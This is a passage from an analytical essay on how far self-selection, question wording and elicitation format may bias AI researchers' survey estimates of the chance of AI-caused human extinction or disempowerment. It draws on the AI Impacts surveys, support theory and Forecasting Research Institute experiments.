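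Self-selection affects means more than medians, because the people it adds give the highest answers. The ten invented researchers from the first section gave answers with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.1%. If the four who gave at least 10% were three times as likely to answer as the other six, correcting for this means counting each of the four a third as much. That lowers the mean to 8.8% and leaves the median at 5%.

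### Bounds that assume nothing about nonrespondents

Limits on the true share can be calculated without guessing at k. Of the 15% of authors who answered, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which is 6% of all authors. The true share therefore lies between 6%, if no nonrespondent would have given that much, and 91%, if all of them would have. The true median has no useful limits, because the 85% who did not answer could put it anywhere between 0% and 100%.

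The limits narrow slowly as the response rate rises. Suppose respondents' opinions stayed the same. If 30% answered, the share giving at least 10% would lie between 11% and 81%. If 70% answered, the share giving at least 5% would lie between 40% and 70%, so the median could still be below 5%. Ruling that out would require a response rate of at least about 87%.

These limits allow for all nonrespondents, 85% of the field, being on the same side of a threshold, which is implausible. But they show that any claim about the whole field, by AI Impacts or its critics, depends on an assumption about nonrespondents. For instance, if researchers on one side of each threshold were at most 1.5 times as likely to respond as those on the other, the true share giving at least 10% would be between 29% and 48%, and the share giving at least 5% would be between 48% and 67%.

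### The rise from 5% to 10%

The median answer to the general question doubled between 2023 and December 2024, but the share giving at least 10% across the three extinction questions rose only from about 46.5% to the 51% reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). With 2,637 answers in one wave and 1,489 in the other, chance alone would rarely produce a 4.5-point gap, so either opinions or the mix of respondents probably changed.

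A 1.2-fold change in the relative response rate would account for the whole gap. Suppose opinion did not change, and worried and unworried authors were equally likely to answer in 2023, at 15%. In the newer wave, when the overall rate was 10%, response rates of 11% among worried authors and 9% among the others would be enough to produce the gap. A 1.13-fold change would explain the doubling of the median, because the share giving a probability of at least 10% on the general question only had to rise from 47% to 50%.

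Changes of that size could easily happen by accident. AI Impacts acknowledges that its methods of contacting people have varied in many small ways from wave to wave. The 2023 results also received press coverage between the two waves, so more of the people invited in December 2024 may have known what the survey would ask. It is unclear whether this would attract worried researchers, put off unworried ones, or lead some worried researchers to skip the survey because they felt it had already made their point.

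This does not make it likely that opinion stayed the same, because a shift in the opposite direction would have hidden part of a real increase. If worried authors had become less likely to answer by the same factor of 1.2, the true share would have risen from 46.5% to about 56%. The ten-point fall between 2022 and 2023 on the long-run impact question is harder to explain by a different mix of respondents, since that would take a 1.5-fold change, or somewhat less if the 2022 dropouts explain part of the fall.

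### What relative response rate is plausible

Grace posted her summary in January 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by careful reasoning, and readers there argued the same day about the size of the effect. The sceptical commenter from the first section, lilly, who has conducted surveys, was reluctant to conclude much about researchers' opinions from a survey with a 15% response rate. Lilly wrote that response rates below about 70% generally raise worries about nonresponse bias, and that the medical journals JAMA and BMJ ask for more than 60% and 65% respectively.

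Grace asked lilly for the source of the belief that many AI researchers are unconcerned, and why it should be less biased than the survey. Lilly cited conversations with two friends who are computer science professors. Friends are an even more selective sample than people who answer an emailed survey, although one of the two was sympathetic to concerns about AI risk and still thought the survey results did not fit colleagues' opinions.

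Paul Christiano, who works on AI risk, estimated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, correcting for this would reduce the share giving at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 40% to 20%. (The formula gives 18%.) He called that a significant revision, but probably comparable to other errors in the survey. He thought a threefold effect was implausibly large, and even a twofold effect would surprise him.

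One of his reasons was that the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI, so opinions about risk had no obvious way to strongly influence the decision to respond. The other was that loosely related traits usually correlate weakly. He referred to the "piranha problem", a statistician's argument that many large, independent effects on the same behaviour cannot coexist. If a person's view of AI risk could double the chance of answering a vaguely worded email, dozens of other attitudes should be able to do the same, and they cannot all have effects that large.

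Christiano, who defended the survey, guessed a factor of about 1.5, the size of the largest differences that AI Impacts had measured between groups such as academics and industry researchers. On that guess, a reported share of 40% might really be 30% or 50%. That is a modest correction to the share of people who gave at least 10%, which he was discussing. It matters more for the median, since a k of 1.4 is enough to bring it below the survey's headline figure of 5%. Even so, a factor of 1.5 is nowhere near enough to make the typical author's estimate negligible.

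His benchmark is also open to doubt, because a researcher's opinion about the future of AI is more closely related to the survey's subject than their employer is, and so could have a larger effect on whether they respond.

Christiano also argued that nonresponse matters less for comparisons over time. That is true of large changes, such as the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moving thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But the rise in the extinction figures is small enough that a minor change in who answers could have produced it.

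Lilly left the discussion without naming a figure, saying that further progress would require the research literature on nonresponse. The survey methodologist Robert Groves and several colleagues wrote much of that literature. In *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004), Groves, Stanley Presser and Sarah Dipko sampled people from groups likely to be interested in a particular topic, such as teachers and new parents, and randomly assigned each person a survey topic. The odds of taking part were roughly 40% higher when the topic was likely to interest the person.

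In a survey with a response rate around 15%, that would mean about 17% of interested people answering and 13% of the others. This is almost exactly the gap that would bring the AI Impacts median to the edge of 5%. But people interested in AI's future aren't necessarily worried about it, and only the part of the effect that is correlated with worry can bias answers to the catastrophe question.

Two later papers show how hard nonresponse bias is to predict. In *Experiments in Producing Nonresponse Bias* (2006), Groves and colleagues tried to create it deliberately by offering surveys on topics that some of the people invited cared about, and got mixed results. *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (2008), by Groves and Emilia Peytcheva, reviewed 59 studies that had estimated nonresponse bias. It found that a survey's response rate was a weak predictor of the bias in its results,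 and that the bias could differ greatly between two figures from the same survey.

Lilly's 70% threshold is therefore a poor test, and so is the main comparison AI Impacts offers in its defence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. The survey's 15% is respectable by that standard, but a response rate, high or low, is not evidence of whether worried and unworried people answered equally often.

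The answers of respondents with little interest in the subject are more informative. Among those who had thought little about it, 34% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. If every nonrespondent held the same views as this group, the true share would be about 35% instead of 38%, which corresponds to a k of less than 1.2. Selection through interest alone therefore cannot bias the estimate much.

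For k to be larger, unworried people would have to stay away for some other reason, such as the dismissiveness in the previous section's invented example, which required a fourfold difference. The largest difference AI Impacts has measured, between academia and industry, is about 1.6-fold. Selection can be much stronger when people know the subject and choose to spend an evening on it, as the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did, but the survey's invitation was vague about its subject.

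On this evidence, a k between 1 and 1.5 seems most likely and a k of 2 is possible. A k of 3 or more would need a mechanism that nobody has identified. The true median on the long-run impact question could easily be a few percent instead of 5%, and lower still if k is at the upper end of that range. The share of authors who would give at least 10% would probably be between 29% and 38%.

A better estimate would need new data, and lilly suggested inviting a random 4,000 authors and paying them $100 each. Grace replied that she had tried paying $100 in 2022 and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate, which lilly found hard to believe. Christiano agreed that a smaller survey with higher pay could be a good way to measure the bias.

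Suppose a large enough payment raised the response rate from 15% to 30%. If only 28% of the people it brought in gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 38% of the usual respondents, the combined share would be 33%. With about 1,200 answers, the five-point drop would be roughly three times its standard error, so the team could be fairly sure it was real. The team would still have to assume that the 70% who did not answer resemble the people the payment brought in.

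## Randomised changes of wording, and what "extinction or disempowerment" covers

Self-selection is hard to test for, because the people whose answers would reveal it don't reply. Researchers can test wording much more easily by randomly assigning respondents different versions of a question. AI Impacts did this with its extinction questions in 2022, 2023 and December 2024.

### What a randomised comparison can show

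Random assignment removes most self-selection bias from a comparison between wordings, though the bias remains in each group's answers. If worried researchers are twice as likely as unworried ones to take the survey, they will be overrepresented about equally in the group that gets the general question and the group that gets the loss-of-control question, so subtracting one group's result from the other's cancels most of the bias.

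Comparisons without random assignment are much harder to interpret. The organisers of the Harvard event added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded" to the general question. But the event differed from the 2023 survey in so many other ways, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges, that nobody can tell how much the added wording contributed to the audience's far higher answers. The organisers could have measured its effect by giving half of the audience the original wording.

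Random assignment measures the effect of wording among people who took the survey, and nonrespondents might react differently. It can also only measure the effects of things that differ between versions. Everyone who got one of the three extinction questions saw the same phrase about disempowerment, typed a percentage, and had already answered the long-run impact question. If any of these shared features pushed answers up, comparing the three groups would not show it.

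### The three extinction questions compared

The table shows the 2023 results that Grace and colleagues report, with the gap between each variant and the general question.

| Question | Change from the general question | n | Median | Share giving at least 10% | Gap in share | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | – | 1,321 | 5% | 47% | – | – |
| Loss-of-control | names a cause | 661 | 10% | 51% | +4 points | 1.7 |
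| 100-year | adds a deadline | 655 | 5% | 41% | −6 points | 2.5 |

The standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. For shares p₁ and p₂ from groups of n₁ and n₂ people, it is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂. For the general and loss-of-control questions it is about 2.4 percentage points, so a gap of 4 points is 1.7 standard errors. If the difference in wording had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven.

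Heaping makes this uncertain difference look large in the medians. The two medians would have been the same if about 40 of the 1,321 people who answered the general question had typed 10% instead of 5%. The shares give little support for concluding from the medians that researchers are twice as worried about losing control of AI as about AI in general.

The effect of the deadline is better established. A gap of 2.5 standard errors would arise by chance about one time in ninety, although the median stayed at 5%. The direction also makes sense, because a catastrophe within 100 years cannot be more likely than a catastrophe at any time. The mean was 14.4% with the deadline and 16.2% without it, so, taking the answers at face value, respondents as a group placed about nine tenths of the risk within the next century.

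Grace and colleagues describe the shares as respondents who gave "at least" a 10% chance in the abstract, but a "greater than 10%" chance in the section on extinction. Only "at least" fits the medians. The median answer to the loss-of-control question was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% of the people who answered had said more than 10%. The share who gave more than 10% must therefore be smaller than the published figures, and it could be much smaller because 10% is such a popular answer.

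The medians followed the same pattern in 2022, at 5% for the general question and 10% for the loss-of-control question. But only 149 people answered the first and 162 the second, so the standard error of a gap between the two shares was nearly 6 points, too large to detect a difference of 4 points. Grace and colleagues do not publish the 2022 shares for each question, and both groups may have been close to the point where the median switches from 5% to 10%, so the repeated pattern adds only a little to the evidence from 2023.

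For December 2024, Portfolio gives separate figures only for the general question. The mean for that question was 18.3%, against 18.2% for all three questions together. If half of the respondents again got the general question, the other two must have averaged about 18.1%. Wording could still have had an effect, because a higher mean for the loss-of-control question could have offset a lower one for the 100-year question.

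AI Impacts uses the variants to draw a conclusion about the whole sample. It argues that anyone who gives 5% to an AI catastrophe within 100 years, or to one with a particular cause, must give at least 5% to an AI catastrophe from any cause at any time, so the median for the general risk is at least 5%. This follows if people's answers are consistent, but the loss-of-control result suggests that their answers about part of the risk and about the whole are not always consistent. The conclusion still holds for 2023 mainly because respondents asked directly about the general risk also gave a median of 5%.

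### Why naming a cause can raise the answer

Losing control of AI systems is one of several ways AI could end or permanently disempower humanity. Terrorists might use AI to design a virus, or governments might fight a war with weapons that AI helped to invent. A consistent person therefore cannot think a catastrophe from loss of control is more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. No respondent answered both questions, so none contradicted themselves. But the loss-of-control question got a larger share of high answers than the general one, which should not happen between two random groups of consistent people except by chance.

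If the true shares were equal, chance would produce a gap of at least 4 points in this direction about one time in twenty. If respondents gave any real weight to viruses and wars, the true share for loss of control should be lower, which makes chance a worse explanation. Some respondents may have read "inability to control" broadly, to include a failure to stop terrorists from using AI. The two questions would then cover almost the same events, which would explain equal answers but not higher ones for loss of control.

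Psychologists have a theory that predicts such results. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge the probability of a description, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different probabilities. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than its alternative B is:

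P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Now suppose A is a general description that covers exactly the cases A₁ and A₂. According to the theory:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Listing the cases brings to mind evidence that the general description did not, so people judge the probability to be higher. Tversky and Koehler asked one group of students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. When they asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%.

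The inequalities do not require s(A) to be at least as large as s(A₁), so a named case can get more support than the general description that includes it. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found an example in 1983. One group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than a thousand people, and another estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood. The second group gave higher probabilities, although every flood in its question would also have counted in the first group's.

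The phrase "future AI advances" may bring few specific dangers to a researcher's mind, while "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" recalls a story familiar from newspapers and films. Suppose the alternative, no such catastrophe, has 95 units of support. If the general wording gets 5 units, the answer is 5%. If the mention of control raises this to 8 units, the answer is 8 ÷ 103, or about 8%, and a respondent who prefers round numbers may well type 10%.

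The theory does not imply that the lower answer is better. A respondent who had forgotten about loss of control would have given too low a number on the general question, and the longer wording would have corrected it. But the longer wording may also make a respondent think only about loss of control and give too high a number.

Support theory also gives critics a more useful argument about all three extinction questions. The questions describe the catastrophe in detail but don't describe the futures in which it does not happen, and according to the theory, people underrate possibilities that are not spelled out. The long-run impact question names four other kinds of outcome, and its mean for the extremely bad outcome was only 9%, though that question also has a different format.

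### Extinction and disempowerment in one number

Each respondent to an extinction question gave one number for the probability that AI either kills everyone or permanently disempowers humanity without killing everyone. The data therefore can't distinguish a researcher who gives 9% to extinction and 1% to disempowerment from one who gives 0.1% to extinction and 9.9% to disempowerment, since both answer 10%.

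No variant asks for the probability of extinction alone, so we cannot tell from the answers how much of the combined probability it accounts for. A consistent respondent gives extinction no higher a probability than the combined outcome, so the 2023 median for extinction alone was between 0% and 5%. The long-run impact question does not help, because it gives extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, and a respondent could also count a permanent worldwide dictatorship as one.

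Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined may have been extinction or comparable disempowerment, because the long-run impact question and the extinction questions got similar results. But the similarity is mostly in the medians. The mean was 9% on the long-run impact question and 16.2% on the general question. One would expect the reverse, because "extremely bad" is the wider category and the long-run impact question assumes that high-level machine intelligence exists. Many respondents must therefore have given inconsistent numbers, so it is risky to infer what they had in mind from the similarity. Even if the inference is right, it does not distinguish extinction from disempowerment.

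The questions also don't define disempowerment. The word "similarly" restricts it to outcomes as permanent and severe as extinction, and a strict reader would count only a future in which humans never again decide anything important. A looser reader might include a world in which most people have lost their jobs and AI systems make most decisions. Another part of the 2023 questionnaire describes two scenarios like this, one in which automation leaves most people economically powerless and one in which powerful AI systems with the wrong goals reduce the role of humans in decisions. More than 30% of respondents thought that each deserved substantial or extreme concern. If some respondents had such futures in mind when they read "disempowerment", their answers could be well above their probability of extinction alone.

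AI Impacts tested its questions on people who said aloud what they thought the questions meant, which probably removed the worst misunderstandings. AI Impacts does not report how those people understood "disempowerment".

There is some evidence that literal extinction is the smaller part of "extinction or disempowerment". AI Impacts noticed that a number of respondents mentioned disempowerment or similarly bad outcomes in their comments, and that AI researchers often seem more concerned about issues other than extinction. But it has not published a count, and comments are a poor basis for estimating a share, because respondents thinking of a less obvious outcome than extinction had more reason to comment.

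Answers to the questions about concern support the same conclusion. In December 2024, according to Portfolio, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figures for the two scenarios about powerful AI with badly set goals were 46% and 43%. However, Grace's team points out that people may find a scenario concerning because it is likely or because it would be terrible. These figures therefore cannot be converted into probabilities of extinction.

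AI Impacts combined extinction and disempowerment to cover every future that would effectively be the end of humanity, including those in which some people are still alive. This is reasonable for many decisions. For example, a government considering limits on AI development has almost as much reason to prevent permanent rule by machines as to prevent extinction.

The organisation concedes, though, that the results are easy to shorten to "risk of extinction", which is misleading if many respondents had something else in mind. It adds that the two phrases may make people think of different causes, which could make the shortened version more misleading than one would expect. A reader who hears "extinction" may think of an engineered virus, while a respondent may have been thinking of people gradually handing over decisions to machines, which calls for different precautions.

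In the research literature, *The AI Risk Spectrum* already presents the 14.4% mean for the 100-year question as AI researchers' estimate of extinction risk, without mentioning disempowerment. The news site Portfolio was more careful, telling readers that the numbers include a permanent and severe loss of human power.

AI Impacts could settle much of this by giving some respondents a fourth variant that mentions only extinction. The difference between their answers and answers to the general question would show how much mentioning disempowerment adds. Support theory predicts that if another group were asked about disempowerment alone, the sum of the two results would exceed the answer to the combined question, so the two should not be added. Other surveys define the catastrophe differently, but they also drew different samples, so comparing them with this survey cannot isolate the effect of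 the definition.

### The charge that the questions suggest the answer

The critics in Scientific American object to more than the word "extinction". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined his invitation after reading the questions. He said many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that the survey focused on how much to worry instead of on a careful analysis of the risks. He also objected that some questions make respondents assume high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every AI researcher accepts.

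The results count against that last objection as an explanation of the 5%. Only the long-run impact question combines a catastrophe with this assumption. Respondents to the general question could give a low number because they doubted that such machines would ever exist, yet its median was the same and its mean was higher. The comparison is imperfect, because people who had just assumed such machines for one question may still have been assuming them when they answered the next.

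Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without a mechanism and was vague about what the AI could do and when. He worries that such talk distracts from more urgent problems.

The variants partly test how more precise questions would change the answers. The loss-of-control question names a broad cause, and more people gave at least 10% on it than on the general question. The 100-year question sets a time limit, and the share giving at least 10% fell by 6 points, but the median did not change. So there is no sign that adding a little detail would make the typical answer much smaller. Van Erven may have wanted something more demanding, such as a full chain of events with a probability for each step. Thinking through every step might well lead respondents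 to lower numbers, but none of the three variants tests this.

Dietterich also objects more broadly that the questions promote the idea they are supposed to measure. A researcher who has never thought about extinction may infer from the survey that serious people consider it possible, and may hesitate to type 0%. Since all three extinction questions could have this effect, comparing the answers to them cannot show whether it occurs.

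Question order provides a better test. AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents answered questions about risks such as misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rulers before they saw extinction mentioned as an example. It was replying to the suspicion that unworried respondents had quit in disapproval, but the point also counts against the idea that the questionnaire primes everyone to think about catastrophe from the start.

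The list of risks that these people saw weakens the reply, because it included an AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe as well as everyday problems. Everyone had also seen "human extinction" as an example of an extremely bad outcome before they reached one of the three extinction questions, which came at the end. A person who has typed 5% for an extremely bad outcome may repeat the number a few pages later to be consistent. The agreement between the medians of the long-run impact question and the extinction questions is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate samples would be.

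AI Impacts could make a much stronger argument with data it already has. The software randomly chose who saw the list of risks, so the team could compare answers to the long-run impact question between respondents who had and hadn't seen the list. With over a thousand people in each half, even a 6-point difference in the share giving at least 10% would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Grace and colleagues do not report this comparison.

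Katja Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, though not at the expense of every other subject. This justifies asking the question but does not address whether the wording raises the answers. Some funders of the effective altruism movement also support her organisation. In response to the suspicion that the movement influences its choice of topics, Grace said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct.

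Another critic in the article, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said the sampling frame left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, FAccT and AIES. She had ignored her own invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. That reason would apply to a survey on any subject. Only refusals like Dietterich's, which had to do with his opinion of the survey, are likely to bias the catastrophe figures.

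### Larger effects in the questions about timing

Wording made a much bigger difference elsewhere in the survey. In 2023, for example, the forecast dates for every task and for every occupation were 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The table shows the year by which the respondents as a group gave each event a 50% chance. The figures for the first three waves come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the newest wave come from Portfolio.

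| Wave | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap has been more than half a century in every wave, and the survey team says it doesn't know why. Wording may not be the only cause, because the lead-up to the two questions also differs. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had already estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would become automatable, and had named a job they expected to be among the last.

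Support theory would fit this pattern. Someone who has just named the hardest job to automate has a concrete reason to think full automation is far away, while someone who reads "every task" may not think of any particular obstacle. People most often named computer and mathematical jobs, which are close to their own.

A cleaner comparison is between the half of respondents who named years for fixed probabilities and the half who gave probabilities for fixed years. Both halves read the same definition of high-level machine intelligence. In 2023, the group that gave years put a 50% chance of it 17 years away, and the group that gave probabilities put that point 34 years away. Each group had more than 800 respondents, and the same bias appeared in 2016 and 2022.

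Researchers asked for probabilities expect powerful AI later than researchers asked for dates. The catastrophe questions all ask for probabilities. If the same tendency applied to them, asking instead for the year by which the risk reaches 10% would make researchers sound more worried. The analogy is loose, though, because most respondents expect high-level machine intelligence to arrive at some point but do not expect a catastrophe.

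Some changes of wording have little effect. In 2023 the team asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave half of the respondents an extra example about reducing bias in AI systems. Across 1,329 answers, the difference between the two groups was negligible, about 3% of a standard deviation.

The timing forecasts moved most when the survey changed whether people gave a date or a probability, or what they had thought about just before answering. The three extinction questions differ much less, by a few words in the same sentence, and everyone answers with a percentage. The similar answers to these questions are good evidence that small edits to the wording have little effect on researchers' numbers, but a different answer format, such as a chance of one in X, could still have a large effect.

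## Experiments on how people state small probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies methods of prediction, has asked college graduates, not AI researchers, for the chance of human extinction from AI both in percent and in the form "1 in X". Their percentages were close to those of experts, but their median answer in the "1 in X" form was about 600,000 times lower.

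### The one-in-X experiment

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to persuade each other. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, and his colleagues reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). To find out what people without special knowledge would say, they also recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

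In the first survey, the graduates stated in percent how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100, and how likely AI was to be the cause. The tournament counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people were left. Unlike the AI Impacts questions, these questions did not cover a future in which machines permanently rule a large human population. The median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, close to the 3% that the tournament's AI experts gave for AI.

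Karger and colleagues then gave the same sample a second survey, which opened with ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The graduates then estimated the chance of each kind of extinction by filling in the X in "1-in-X".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percent | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | How many times lower |
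|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270.

Judging by the medians, AI made up two fifths of the total extinction risk in the first survey and half of it in the second, which used the new format. The graduates seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how dangerous AI was compared with other threats, but very little idea of what probability to give that danger.

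Medians do not show how many people changed their answers. In the extreme case, almost half of the graduates could have repeated their first answers while everyone else dropped to one in many millions. Distinguishing such a split from a shift by nearly everyone would require the individual answers.

If AI researchers reacted as strongly, their median would fall from 5% to about 1 in 12 million. Even a much weaker reaction, cutting the median by a factor of 50, would lower it to 0.1%.

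Karger explained the idea behind the second survey in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that people who name a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. He recalled a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. She seems to have used 15% to mean "not very likely".

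### Whether the examples corrected the answers or anchored them

The second survey asked for odds instead of percentages, added the examples, and questioned people who had already answered the first. Any of these changes could have lowered the numbers. Someone who gets the same question again, now with examples about lightning and presidents, may conclude that the researchers thought the first answer was too high.

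Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed in the comments about which change mattered most. One expected the odds format to have a large effect even with few examples, because people mostly see odds used for rare events such as lottery wins. An estimate of 0.1% felt low to this reader and one in a thousand felt high, though they are equal. Another reader suspected that the long list of rare events mattered most, and proposed two more surveys to separate the causes. One would show the rare events as tiny percentages, and the other would keep the odds but use more common events, such as dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

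In the follow-up that Karger described, his team changed only the examples, cutting those with the lowest probabilities, and asked members of the public again. Several people chose the lowest probability that was left. Karger could not tell whether they were bad at judging small probabilities or only wanted to say that the risk was very low. If they only wanted to say that it was low, their answers just ranked AI extinction as less likely than anything on the list. Someone who really believed that the chance was 1 in 30 million would have no reason to change that answer because an example had been removed.

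Examples of rare events can therefore anchor answers low, just as a scale from 0 to 100 may anchor them high. At least one of the graduates' two answers, and possibly both, badly misstated their beliefs, so the second survey does not establish what they had believed all along.

Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that the chance of a person in the United States dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. He said the true figure is around 1 in 50,000.

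But lightning and bee stings are similar kinds of accident, and statisticians count the deaths from both. None of the published examples resembles an AI catastrophe in that way. They give the chance that something happens to one person out of millions, which is tiny because the event affects so few people. Extinction would happen to everyone or to no one, so the odds of being struck by lightning are little help in judging its probability. Karger accepts that moving from events with a track record to events without one is hard. He hopes to do it gradually, for example by asking how likely lightning will be to kill a random person fifty years from now, a question for which past records are still useful but less so.

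It is unknown whether AI researchers would be affected as much as the graduates were. A staff member of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's experts, most of whom had already formed considered views, and on superforecasters, who are more used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that, with a difference of six orders of magnitude, experts could be far less affected than the public and still lower their answers a thousandfold. Only an experiment on experts could settle this, and Karger said in September 2024 that his team had not run one.

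The institute had anticipated the problem. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), a proposal by Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock for this kind of research, has a section on choosing elicitation tools. But the team used the standard format, and Karger later counted this among the tournament's weaknesses.

After the tournament, the institute made better elicitation one of its research aims. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, described plans to test whether skilled, well-paid forecasters contradict themselves about very small probabilities, and whether they judge them accurately in simulated worlds where the right answer is known. Another plan was to ask people only whether a risk is higher or lower than a comparison such as lightning, a method borrowed from research on perception. By the time of the interview, Atanasov was leading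 a large experiment on rare and moderately rare events, and some formats had produced more accurate answers than others. Karger warned that the team had data from only a few hundred people and did not know whether the result would hold up.

### Whole numbers, fifty-fifty and five boxes

The one-in-X experiment shows that the format can change answers greatly, but it doesn't explain why a researcher would type 5%. Several known habits could inflate such answers, and each should produce a different pattern in the researchers' published numbers. Kauk found that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the general question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5%.

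A researcher who thinks of percentages as the whole numbers from 0 to 100 must round a one-in-10,000 chance to either 0% or 1%. Grace says she would not be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers in her data stood for tiny fractions of a percent.

But this hardly affects the median or the mean. The median depends on how many people are on each side of 5%, and a person who typed 1% and meant 0.01% is below 5% either way. Even if 30% of respondents had typed 1% and meant zero, the mean of 16.2% would be only 0.3 points too high.

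**Heaping on 5% and 10%.** Rounding to a familiar number can distort the median more, because the published median is itself such a number, 5%. Someone who rounds to the nearest multiple of five answers 5% for anything between 2.5% and 7.5%. The true median could therefore be as low as 2.5%, half the published one, if everyone who answered 5% had 2.5% in mind. Rounding also affects the share of people who gave at least 10%, since some of them may have had 8% in mind.

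**"Fifty-fifty" as "I don't know".** In *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that surveys asking for probabilities collect too many answers of 50%. They proposed that many people who give this answer are thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty" and mean that they have no idea. AI researchers who feel unable to judge the chance of extinction might also answer 50% for this reason.

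If 10% of the respondents to the general question typed 50% to mean "I don't know", removing them would lower the mean from 16.2% to 12.4%. The median would become the answer now at the 45th percentile, because everyone removed was above the middle. On the extinction questions that answer is still 5%, as in Grace's worst case for skipped questions. So this habit may well explain part of the high means, but not the median.

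Some people without an opinion may give a low number instead of 50%, because 50% sounds alarming in a question about the end of humanity. Their answers would not create a peak at 50%, and nobody could identify them from the numbers alone.

The long-run impact question asks people to divide 100% among five outcomes. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen studied this format in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They proposed that people start by giving every listed outcome the same probability and then adjust too little. The answers therefore depend on how the researcher divided up the possibilities, an effect known as partition dependence. In their five studies, the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

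With five outcomes the starting point is 20% each. A simple way to write the effect down is:

stated probability = w × (1 ÷ number of outcomes) + (1 − w) × considered probability

Here w is the weight of the starting point, between 0 and 1. If the starting point is 20%, a researcher's considered probability of an extremely bad outcome is 0.1%, and w is 0.25, the stated probability is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 0.1%, or about 5%. A moderate bias could therefore raise a very small probability to the published median.

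This cannot have happened to everyone, because nobody with a w of 0.25 could answer below 5%, and 42% of respondents did. For someone who answered 2%, w can be at most 0.1.

The extinction questions provide a better test because each describes a single event. The event either happens or does not, so a respondent who starts from equal chances starts at 50%. If the typical researcher gave that starting point much weight, the median on the general question should be well above the median on the long-run impact question. A w of 0.1, for example, adds up to 5 points to the first and only 2 to the second. Both medians were 5% in 2023. Heaping could hide a small difference, and the two questions don't describe quite the same outcomes, but there is no sign of a strong pull on the typical respondent.

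Partition dependence may help to explain why the mean was 7 points higher on the general question than for "extremely bad", although "extremely bad" is the broader category. If one respondent in ten had no opinion and so answered 50% to the general question and 20% to the other, those people alone would account for 3 of the 7 points. Everyone who reached the general question had already answered the other one, so researchers could look for such people in the public data.

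AI Impacts could test for partition dependence directly by giving some respondents a version of the question with the two bad outcomes merged into one. If respondents gave the merged outcome much less probability than the two separate outcomes combined, the number of outcomes listed would be influencing the answers.

### Grace's replies

None of these habits would make a typical researcher state a one-in-a-million probability as 5%. The 5% could still be a figure of speech, like Khan's 15%, for something a person considers unlikely but does not want to rule out. Grace responds to this possibility in the AI Impacts FAQ with several arguments, some stronger than others.

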